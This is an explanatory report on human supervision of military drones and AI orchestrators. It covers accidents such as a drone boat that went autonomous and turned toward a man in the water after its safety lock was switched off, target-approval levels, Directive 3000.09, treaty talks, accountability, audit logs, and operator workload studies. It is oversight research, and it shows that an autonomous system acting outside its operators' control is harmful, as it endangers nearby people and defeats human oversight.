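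In July, a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, made the boats. Both declined to comment, as did the Navy. One unnamed person blamed software failures and human error, but that isn't enough to establish the cause. Whatever the cause, a stalled vehicle is an obstacle to the others, so an agent that loses one should immediately route the rest around it.

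The accident with a known cause happened on 23 June at Channel Islands Harbor, where support boats were towing drone boats out to sea for a test. One drone boat sped up and passed the boat towing it, capsizing the towing boat and throwing its captain into the water. He declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes the Navy's preliminary finding that an "inadvertent command" to the drone boat turned its engine on.

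According to an excerpt from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that switched off the safety lock meant to keep the boat out of autonomous mode. In that mode, the software had to keep the boat 80 metres from every other object, but the boat was on a tow rope. It sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the support boat, and the captain had no way to take control of it. After he fell in, the drone boat turned towards him, for reasons that remain unclear, and another captain put his own boat between them. A third boat pulled the first captain out of the water. All this took about three minutes.

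The mistake affected only one boat, but any operator who controls a group from one screen could make it, since commands for different vehicles may look much alike. Afterwards, the drone boats got a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. These changes help people standing nearby, but would not help an operator at the base controlling an aircraft 9 kilometres away. That operator's station should require a separate confirmation, naming the vehicle, before it unlocks a higher level of authority.

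## Authorising force and answering for the result

An operator who sends Air Two to the wrong truck can call it back, though the detour uses some battery and leaves the perimeter less closely watched. If the aircraft were armed, the same mistake could kill people. The law of armed conflict applies to the decision to attack whether or not software helps to make it. Those who plan or carry out an attack must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions. These judgements depend on facts that can change between the operator's approval and the attack.

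### What the operator approves

Suppose that one vehicle at the base is armed. The operator can approve a particular target, a class of targets within a place and time, or only a mission:

| Approval | What the operator knows when approving | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| A particular target: "this truck, object 14" | Which object it is, where it is and what recent video shows around it | Which vehicle acts and when, and whether the object in view is still the approved one |
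| A class within limits: "trucks of this type, on this stretch of road, until 14:30" | The description, the limits and what usually happens there | Which objects fit the description, and whether anyone else is nearby |
| A mission: "protect the convoy" | The purpose and any standing limits | What counts as a threat, and which objects to attack, where and when |

An operator who approves a particular target has the most information when deciding, but that information soon becomes outdated. Six minutes after the operator approves an attack on a truck, a family may be standing beside it, or a different truck may have taken its place. The approval should expire quickly, and lapse if the camera loses sight of the target. Approving individual targets also gives little protection against automation bias.

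With a class of targets, the operator has to judge objects that nobody has seen yet. The limits on place and time determine how many harmless objects the software could mistake for a target. Suppose that six harmless vehicles an hour use the road and the software wrongly puts 5 percent of them in the approved class. Three pass during a 30-minute approval, and the chance of at least one mistake is:

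1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

During a two-hour approval, twelve pass, and the chance rises to 46 percent even though the software is the same. These figures are invented and assume independent errors.

An operator who approves only a mission leaves open what counts as a target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Approving a class of targets within limits at least narrows down the place and time. At the base, the operator should normally approve each particular target, because only this one of the three kinds of approval lets the operator look for bystanders first. Defence against an incoming missile is the obvious exception, since there may be no time to ask for approval.

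### Who chose the targets in Swarm Forge?

Public accounts of a demonstration don't always make clear what the operator approved. On 8 January 2026, the Pentagon held its first Swarm Forge experiment, in which four drones attacked three simulated tanks. Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that one human operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Those details presumably included the timing and the division of work.

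The narrator of the Pentagon's own video, however, says that the lead drone identifies what needs to be hit. If so, the operator may have approved only a mission or a class of targets. Both accounts could be true if the operator picked the targets and the lead drone then located them with its own sensors, but the video, at less than a minute and a half, is too short to show whether this happened. It would help to know whether the operator designated each target before or after the drone first identified it.

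### What Directive 3000.09 requires

In the US military, this difference helps determine which rules apply. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A system that acts on approval of a particular target is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that picks its own targets for a mission is autonomous. If the operator approves a class of targets, the system could be either, depending on how specific the class is.

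The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt. The interface must make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will, report the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

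The system must also complete an attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it has to end the attack or get more input from the operator. If the link to the operator is lost, its only option is to end the attack.

The directive requires most autonomous weapons to have approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. It doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, so it doesn't apply to the agent's work while all six vehicles carry only cameras. A system that defends an installation against sudden or overwhelming attack is exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises it and it selects only equipment, not people, as targets. An armed aircraft that searched the road and chose its own targets would probably need both approvals.

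A substantial change to an approved system's algorithms, missions or targets requires a new review if it takes the system outside what the officials approved. This could be awkward for an orchestrator, because its developer may replace the language model several times a year, and somebody would have to decide each time whether the change was substantial.

The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text, and the Arms Control Association pointed out that the phrase remained unexplained. US officials have defended the flexible wording by arguing that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. That is a fair point, since the time available can range from seconds for stopping missiles to days for attacking a bridge. But outsiders cannot tell from the wording whether a 20-second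 veto, or a class of targets approved two hours earlier, would meet the standard.

Outsiders also cannot see how the department applies the directive. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to give any information about specific weapons in the review process. Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of waivers of the directive, which appears in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

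### A revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave it 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year. News coverage up to early December did not report a new version, so the 2023 text appears to still be in force, though the department could have revised it without publicity.

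Gallego (2026), a US senator, doubted that such a short deadline left enough time to analyse the risks and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a broader change, which would count the whole chain of software from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system. An orchestrator that chose targets and an armed vehicle that attacked them would then come under the same review. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a related measure, considered by the House of Representatives, that would require guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about force. The measure could cover software for unarmed vehicles if it selected targets for somebody else to attack.

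Bloomberg reviewed an unpublished Pentagon targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that foresees AI starting actions while humans monitor it, which would move the operator from in the loop to on the loop. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried the Bloomberg report, says the doctrine adds that faster warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two statements do not strictly conflict, because the official described present practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. However, an operator's training and screen should match the arrangement in use.

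Senators also proposed a law that would require personnel to monitor deployed autonomous weapons consistently and to remain responsible for them (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would make the directive's key phrase a legal duty, but it repeats the phrase without defining it.

### The treaty talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Such a treaty would probably bar an operator from approving a class of people as targets, but might still allow approval of a class of equipment within tight limits.

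Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules before the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported such rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) includes Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, even though it is fighting a war in which drones are central.

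Opponents of a treaty have generally argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. The June memorandum also presents AI as a way to carry out precise operations that harm fewer civilians. More accurate software could well reduce civilian harm, but only if people set the right limits on where and when it may attack. Supporters reply that existing law assumes a person can foresee and limit the effects of an attack, which the ICRC says is difficult with autonomous weapons.

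The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. In October, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

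That majority could not decide the outcome because the convention's 128 member states work by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings during the week. The experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, so talks under the two-year mandate can build on those elements. But the mandate creates no new legal duty for an operator or commander in the meantime.

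### The argument over meaningful human control

Many supporters of a treaty want it to guarantee "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Unless someone defines "meaningful", it is no more precise than "appropriate levels of human judgment". In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed three conditions: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information to know that the attack is lawful; and designers have tested the weapon and trained the operators well enough to make that control effective.

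A veto can fail this test. If the 20-second veto window that the operator missed while studying the truck had been for an attack, the operator could have stopped the attack but would not have made an informed decision about it.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for human control in their philosophical paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, such as the presence of civilians. The outcome must also be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and accepted responsibility for its use. Neither condition requires a person to approve every attack, so a commander who sets narrow limits could have more control than an operator who approves proposals all day.

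In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Merel Ekelhof criticised the debate's focus on the last person in the chain, arguing that military organisations spread decisions about force over a long process of planning and checking. A pilot who releases a weapon at given coordinates may know little about the target, because intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders have already examined it. This is a good objection to rules that consider only the operator's final approval. But earlier checks offer less reassurance when the operator approves a whole mission, because nobody will have examined a target that the software has yet to choose.

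The United States has resisted the phrase for a related reason. Its representatives say that weapons should carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and that direct control is only one way to achieve this. The Defense Innovation Unit set a demanding version of that aim for its orchestrator challenge. General Donovan said that the human, as "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. He also wanted greater speed, which leaves people less time to understand it. In the experiments on checking plans, operators approved some wrong ones even with a good display and only two options. A rule on human control would therefore be more useful if it specified the information and time an operator must have, and required tests of whether people could use them.

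### Who answers for a wrong attack

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does. The programmer could not predict the machine's choice, the commander did not order it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be unethical, because a just war requires somebody to answer for civilian deaths.

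The usual reply is command responsibility, the doctrine that commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Strictly, the doctrine fits a human operator better than an agent, because software cannot commit a crime. But commanders also answer for their own decisions. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in "Out of the Loop" (2013) that a human still decides how to program an autonomous weapon and when to use it, and can be held accountable for those decisions.

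An invented case makes the disagreement easier to judge. Suppose that an armed vehicle from the base attacks a harmless van:

| What went wrong | Who has to answer | What the judgement depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The commander allowed attacks on any van on a busy road | Commander | Whether the commander knew about the civilian traffic |
| The operator approved the attack although the screen showed people nearby | Operator | Whether the warning was clear and there was time to read it |
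| The agent entered a larger area than the operator had ordered | Developer and the officials who accepted the software | Whether tests had revealed the fault |
| The vehicle software mistook the van for the approved truck | Developer, those officials and possibly the commander | Whether they knew how often this happened in similar conditions |
| Everyone took proper care, but a rare error occurred | The state, and perhaps no individual | Whether it was reasonable to accept the risk |

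In the first four rows, there are people to question, so Sparrow's conclusion is too broad for an agent that works within human orders. The case in the last row is closer to his worry, though it can also occur when an ordinary missile malfunctions. Delegation makes it more likely, because an attack can result from several small errors, none serious enough to make one person guilty of a war crime. The state can still owe compensation, but that does not satisfy those who want an individual to answer for the attack.

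Once an investigation has shown that the software confuses vans with trucks in evening light, a commander who uses it again at dusk can no longer call the error unforeseeable. This is the strongest part of the reply to Sparrow, but this argument holds only if somebody investigates the first mistake and tells the commander what caused it.

The opposite danger is that the person closest to a failure gets the blame even if they had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". At the base, that person would be the operator, whose name is on the approval. An operator who had ten seconds, an outdated picture and no realistic way to check it should not be blamed for a commander's or developer's choices.

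Developers' responsibilities are less settled. Directive 3000.09 requires those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to take appropriate care, and makes the department's own personnel responsible for developing and using AI. A contractor's duties depend largely on its contract and on ordinary law. Some developers also try to limit what the military may do with their models, as OpenAI reportedly did in the orchestrator challenge. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that Anthropic refused to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons because it considered frontier AI too unreliable. At that time, the department was not publicly known to be using any such model in an autonomous weapon.

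The Pentagon wants vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If a developer has to give up any say over how its models are used, it seems fair for the department to take more of the responsibility for choosing unsuitable uses. The developer would still have to answer for hidden faults and misleading claims about reliability.

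Nguyen and Horowitz note that the June memorandum keeps accountability within the military chain of command instead of giving it to outside regulators. The commander's superiors would then judge decisions made under their own policies, which makes a reliable record more important.

### Records that show who decided what

The directive requires technology and data that the relevant personnel can audit. To reconstruct one attack, investigators would need at least these records:

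| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| What did the commander allow? | Limits on targets, place and time, with the author and time of every change |
| What did the operator order? | Audio, transcript and the form that the language model filled in |
| What could the operator see? | A recording of the screen, including the age of the information and any warnings |
| Who chose the target? | The times when software first identified it and when the operator designated and approved it |
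| What did the agent decide? | Its data, the options it compared, its level of authority and its software version |
| What did the vehicle do? | Commands received, sensor images, link status and actions taken |

All these records need a common clock. Suppose the operator withdraws approval at 14:05:10 and the vehicle's log puts the attack at 14:05:15. If the vehicle's clock was ten seconds fast, the attack came five seconds before the withdrawal, not five seconds after it. Investigators also need to know when the vehicle received the withdrawal, so they can tell whether the order never arrived or the vehicle failed to follow it.

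Investigators need a language model's actual inputs and outputs, because an explanation the model writes after the event cannot replace them. They also need the model's exact version and settings so that engineers can try to reproduce the result.

The Pentagon has a similar rule for building software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, that makes developers fully accountable for code written with AI and requires a record of the models, versions and significant datasets used. The record could help investigators trace a fault to its origin, but they would also need comparable details about the models running during the mission.

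Even a complete log cannot show what the operator noticed or understood, since a screen recording shows only what they could have read. If a vehicle loses its link and is then destroyed, the only copy of its last images may be lost with it. An armed vehicle should therefore send its latest data before an attack whenever it can, and the base should store the approval separately.

Somebody also has to review the records for near misses before an accident happens. Otherwise, a commander may not learn about a recurring fault until it has killed someone. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office survey of officials from ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.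 Some projects were still at an early stage, and the sample is too small to represent the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. A copy of the records should also go to an office outside the unit, because the commander, the operator and the developer may each have reasons to prefer a different account of what happened.

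## Setting the number of vehicles per operator and testing it

A review of near misses may show that an operator overlooked a warning because too many vehicles needed attention at once. The base has six vehicles, and its commander may want ten. Before adding more, the commander needs an estimate of how many vehicles one operator can supervise and a test of that estimate at the base.

### Fan-out

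Fan-out is the estimated number of vehicles one operator can supervise. The simplest version needs only two figures. Neglect time is how long a vehicle works acceptably without the operator's attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back to acceptable performance. Suppose an aircraft works by itself for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help. During those 120 seconds, the operator can help four other aircraft for 30 seconds each. Adding the first aircraft makes five:

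fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 120 / 30 + 1 = 5

This describes an ideal schedule, in which the vehicles are identical, have separate tasks and never need help at the same moment. The operator deals with them one at a time, notices every problem immediately and loses no time switching between them.

Neglect time also depends on what level of performance is considered acceptable. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich draw a curve of how a robot's performance declines after the user last paid attention to it. Neglect time ends where the curve crosses a chosen threshold, so a stricter threshold gives a lower fan-out for the same robot. They also point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time just by slowing the robot down. An aircraft that searched the road at half speed would need attention less often, but the convoy might arrive before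 the aircraft finished.

Interaction time is hard to measure because much of it is thinking, which an observer cannot see. Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring fan-out directly. One way is to add robots until the team's performance stops improving, which takes many trials. The other is to give people more robots than they can use and count, at intervals, how many are working acceptably. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood then divide the time a robot stays active per instruction by the fan-out to find the interaction effort. If operators keep five aircraft working and each stays active for 150 seconds per instruction, each instruction must take about 30 seconds, including the thinking.

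### Vehicles that wait

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting for the operator. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator helps another, or it may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. With 20 seconds of waiting for each interaction, the example becomes:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 120 / (30 + 20) + 1 = 3.4

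In practice, that means three vehicles instead of five. The formula treats all waiting as time lost to the operator. This is reasonable when the operator has overlooked a vehicle, but too strict when the operator is busy helping another one, because that help already counts as interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more conservative upper limit, not a prediction of the exact number.

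In a test of the idea, 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. The software's help ranged from showing the schedule as a text table to arming and firing automatically unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. Each person had one level of help and completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

Waiting in a queue averaged 35 seconds, while waiting because the operator had not noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds. For example, operators forgot to release aircraft from holding patterns or let them fly into threat areas. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waiting times, the estimated capacity in the harder session fell by 36 percent with the most automated version and by up to 67 percent with the others.

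One version highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes to relieve them. People using it focused so much on improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. The experiment had only three people at each level, too few to rank the four versions reliably. But the difference between 35 and 264 seconds suggests that better alerts would increase capacity more than faster controls would.

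### From averages to queues

Fan-out uses average times, although a vehicle may need help after ten seconds or ten minutes. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme replaced the averages with samples of recorded behaviour: how vehicles' states change with and without an operator's attention, how long operators take to pick the next vehicle, and which one they pick. A simulation then combines the samples thousands of times to estimate how the whole team will perform.

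Crandall and colleagues had 64 people direct teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to carry objects out of a building before it blew up, destroying any robots still inside. People collected more objects with each increase in team size up to six robots, but not significantly more with eight. They also lost more robots with four than with two, and more with six or eight than with four. The researchers built their model from recordings of the 16 people who had the least automated version of the system. It reproduced the number of objects those people collected almost exactly, but slightly overestimated how many robots they lost in the larger teams.

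The score counted each lost robot as one object. If adding two robots brought in two more objects but lost an extra half a robot per mission on average, the larger team would score higher under this rule, but lower if each lost robot counted as ten objects. The best team size therefore depends on how much a commander values a robot, which neither fan-out nor this model can determine. An improving score also does not mean that the operator still knows what is going on. In the RoboLeader experiment, operators were less aware of the situation with eight robots than with four.

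Crandall and colleagues assumed that the operator handles identical, independent vehicles one at a time. A US Navy project allowed for a mixed fleet and for software that does part of the work. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes the project's model, which treats tasks as customers in a network of queues and the operator, software agents and vehicles as servers. A task can pass from one server to another and back. At the base, an inspection of the truck would pass from the operator to the agent, then to an aircraft, and finally back to the operator as video to judge. If tasks are piling up at that last step, adding another aircraft will only lengthen the queue. The description includes no test results. In *Dynamic Operator Overload*, Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014) adapted fan-out into a dynamic model for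 predicting workload.

### What an agent changes

An agent lets the operator instruct a group of vehicles at once instead of one at a time. Suppose that, without an agent, each vehicle needs three orders every ten minutes and each order takes 20 seconds. Six vehicles would then take up six of every ten minutes. With an agent, the operator might spend one minute in every ten on orders for the whole group, whether it has six vehicles or sixty.

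Exceptions still grow with the fleet, because every added vehicle can get stuck, find something suspicious or run into bad weather. If each vehicle needs 45 seconds of attention every ten minutes, ten vehicles need 450 seconds, or 75 percent of the operator's time. The orders come on top of that:

| Vehicles | Time spent on exceptions | With 60 seconds of group orders | Average wait for attention |
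|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45% | 55% | 37 s |
| 8 | 60% | 70% | 68 s |
| 10 | 75% | 85% | 135 s |
| 12 | 90% | 100% | 405 s |

The last column uses a standard queuing formula and counts only the exceptions. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, vary in length and are handled in the order they arrive. The average wait is the average length of a request multiplied by b / (1 − b), where b is the share of time the operator is busy. For ten vehicles, this is 45 × 0.75 / 0.25, or 135 seconds. The formula overstates the longest waits because a vehicle that is already waiting does not usually send another request. Even so, waits would still grow faster than the number of vehicles.

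Cummings and Mitchell cite three studies, one of them by Cummings and Guerlain, for the claim that performance drops significantly once people are busy more than 70 percent of the time. Schmidt's 1978 simulations of air traffic control found that average delays rose rapidly between 65 and 75 percent. The table shows no sudden jump at 70 percent, so it is better used as a planning limit than as a law. Here it would allow eight vehicles, with no time to spare. Simple fan-out would allow 13, because 600 divided by 45 is 13.3.

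The ceiling also applies only if the 45 seconds include the time the operator takes to notice and understand the problem. A designer who times only the mouse clicks will underestimate how long the operator needs.

The agent can reduce the time the operator spends on exceptions by resolving some itself. If that cut the 45 seconds to 30, ten vehicles and the group orders would take 60 percent of the operator's time. But the operator would then see fewer of the small problems that show how the mission is going.

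Exceptions also don't always come at random. If a radio mast fails, ten vehicles may need attention at once, and if the operator spends 45 seconds on each, the last would wait 405 seconds. The agent should therefore ask the operator one question about all ten, such as whether to bring them home, instead of sending ten alerts.

### The OFFSET exercise

The largest published trial of one person directing a mixed group of real vehicles took this approach much further. It was the final field exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme, held in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, on a site built for training soldiers in urban combat. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes how one of the programme's two main teams performed, and begins its answer to the title's question with "Yes!"

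Under the basic fan-out formula, one operator could manage 100 vehicles that each needed 30 seconds of help only if each vehicle could work alone for nearly 50 minutes at a time. But the aircraft's batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. The system avoided this problem by having the operator, called the swarm commander, give orders to groups while software chose the vehicles.

The vehicles were small rovers and multi-rotor aircraft that cost roughly $750 to $3,900 each. The commander ordered tactics, similar to the plays described earlier, such as surveying a building, cordoning off an area or exploring inside. A central program, the dispatcher, turned these orders into instructions for the vehicles. For each tactic, the commander could specify individual vehicles or an existing group, or leave the choice to the dispatcher. The dispatcher looked for suitably equipped vehicles close to the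 site. The vehicles planned their own routes, and an aircraft with a low battery could automatically swap with another.

Before each shift, the team prepared a mission plan with several phases, and the commander started each phase with a signal. The first phase usually sent vehicles around the town to gather information, and later phases acted on what they found. Printed tags stood for hostile fighters, civilians, bombs and other objects. Some tags could put a vehicle out of action until a medic revived it. For aircraft, a person did this by walking through the launch area with a Bluetooth device.

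The commander worked in a virtual-reality headset, in a room with no view of the vehicles. The display showed the town as a three-dimensional model that the commander could turn, enlarge or move with hand controllers. Vehicles that shared a tactic had the same colour. The commander could point at a vehicle to see its equipment, battery level, current task and planned route. Side panels listed the active tactics and the known hazards. The commander did not watch live video from the vehicles, because the team had found it of little use outdoors in earlier exercises. The images were poor and the radio network had limited capacity.

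### How busy the commanders were

Two people took turns as commander. During 12 shifts, software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. A score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377 were overload. Adams and colleagues report this as 3.2 percent, but it is 3.1 percent.

The average conceals large differences between shifts:

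| Shift | Vehicles available | Overload estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 72 of 761 (9.5%) |
| 13 November | 74 real, 20 simulated | 25 of 1,123 (2.2%) |
| 16 November, with official visitors | 91 real, 30 simulated | 127 of 1,648 (7.7%) |
| 17 November, 12:00 | Varied; 81 real and 30 simulated at the end | 76 of 1,250 (6.1%) |
| 17 November, 14:00 | 31 real | 0 of 757 |
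| 18 November, 13:30, two commanders | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0 of 1,046 |

The highest rate came on a rainy day when the team worked in a hotel conference room with only 26 simulated vehicles, so the number of vehicles did not determine workload by itself. The overall figure is also weaker evidence about supervising 100 vehicles than it seems, because about a quarter of the estimates came from four shifts with no more than 31.

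On 16 November, the plan was to launch everything at once for the visitors. The commander deployed 74 real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, many of them several times. Vehicles blocked one another over the launch area, and the commander sent extra orders to free them. During those 35 minutes, 16 percent of the estimates indicated overload. The longest unbroken spell of overload in the shift came just afterwards and lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still active, which were out of action and which needed batteries.

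The longest period of overload in the exercise lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, on 17 November. The radio network had failed repeatedly, and the commander was trying to issue orders while the team restarted the system with 30 simulated vehicles. Under the fan-out formula, 30 vehicles should be easier to control than 100, but the formula does not include time spent working out why nothing responds.

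Both commanders found it hard work to choose vehicles by name. One felt "red lined" when the dispatcher could not be trusted to choose, because it mixed real and simulated vehicles. Launching a real aircraft by mistake could have endangered people in the launch area. This commander also described giving orders as "flying blind" when the displayed positions were at least half a minute old.

### How far the "Yes!" holds

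The exercise showed that one trained person could launch and redirect dozens of real vehicles through group orders, and most of the time was not overloaded. The evidence for 100 vehicles is weaker. The 74 vehicles counted over 35 minutes may not all have been active at once, and the number active fell steeply as tags put vehicles out of action. In the main shifts with a single commander, 81 to 93 real vehicles took part, and simulated ones brought the total above 100. On 17 November a commander had more than 100 vehicles on tasks at once, but all of them were simulated.

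The 12,181 readings came from only two commanders, which is a very small sample. Both had helped to develop the system since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Their results may show what an expert can do after years of practice, but not how an ordinary soldier would manage after a two-week course.

The workload estimates also have a serious gap. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used a fixed average for visual workload, taken from a model of a different job in which one person supervised one aircraft. Watching the display was probably a large part of the commander's work, but the fixed average could not rise when the display became crowded, so the software may have missed some overload. It may also have reported overload that did not occur, because stress raised the commanders' heart rates and made them seem physically busier than they were.

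Other people did part of the job. Safety spotters watched the vehicles in the field, a crew changed batteries, and someone else ran the dispatcher. A team member also told the commander which mission plan and tactics to use, such as surveying a particular building. The commander at the example base has no one to do this and must decide what the vehicles should do as well as how to order them to do it.

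Finally, nobody ran the same mission under the same conditions with 20 vehicles, an ordinary screen or several operators sharing the fleet for comparison. The last shift had two commanders, but one found it easier and the other found it harder because they had to keep telling each other what they were doing. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed the missions, but without a comparison we cannot tell how much better or worse a smaller fleet would have done.

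Adams was more cautious in Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. She called the work a "first step" towards the data such systems will need and said it was not a final solution.

### Counting the whole crew

A ratio such as "one operator to 100 vehicles" can refer to the number of vehicles prepared, launched, working at once or properly supervised. These numbers can differ widely. On the last day of OFFSET, the team had 190 real and simulated vehicles available, and its two commanders deployed 110 of them. Similarly, counting the US Navy's 30 idling boats in May 2025 would not have shown how many it could direct.

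Smaller demonstrations had lower ratios of vehicles to operators. Swarm Forge had four drones to one operator, but the ratio of drones to crew would be lower if anyone else prepared, launched or watched over the drones. Published accounts of the orchestrator challenge give no ratio.

Support work can grow faster than the operator's workload. Keeping 81 aircraft in the air continuously on batteries that last 10 to 20 minutes would take 243 to 486 battery changes an hour. People still have to make those changes, although the agent can schedule them.

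The base shows how much the choice of ratio matters. Suppose it needs three people for batteries, repairs and watching video, however the vehicles are controlled:

| Arrangement | People controlling vehicles | Support staff | Vehicles per controller | Vehicles per crew member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six remote pilots | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| One operator with an agent | 1 | 3 | 6 | 1.5 |

Delegation multiplies the operator's ratio by six but the crew's ratio by only 2.25. The crew saving is still large, and it is the one that matters to a commander who has to house and feed everyone. On a base with three shifts a day, the second arrangement needs 12 people rather than one.

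### An acceptance test

An acceptance test can show whether the base's own operators will notice a failed vehicle during a quiet period, which no formula can predict. The testers should plant faults and record what happens, first in a simulator with the same screens, orders and side tasks that the operator will have in service. Those tasks include interpreting the video, which someone other than the operator did in the IMPACT evaluation.

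| Planted fault | What the operator should do | What the testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes 5 minutes over the truck instead of the 15 ordered | Reject or correct the plan | Share of wrong plans caught, and share of right plans rejected |
| The agent proposes a valid plan that leaves the west fence unwatched | Notice the gap and either accept it knowingly or change the plan | Whether the operator can name the gap after approving |
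| Ground Two stops, and the display still shows the watch as running | Find the problem and arrange cover | Time to notice, and time until a camera covers the ditch again |
| Air Two loses its link just before a stop order | Treat the order as undelivered | Whether the operator tells soldiers that the area is safe |
| The whole radio network fails | Decide what to do about the group before looking at single vehicles | Time to a first useful order, and vehicles lost |
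| The agent stops sending reports | Notice the silence and take over | Time to notice, and time to a workable plan |

Testers should record intervention time in three parts: from the start of the fault to the operator noticing it, from noticing to giving an order, and from the order to the vehicle's response. If noticing takes most of the time, as in the experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, faster controls will help little. Testers should also measure the operator's awareness with the freeze method and take a workload rating after each part of the mission.

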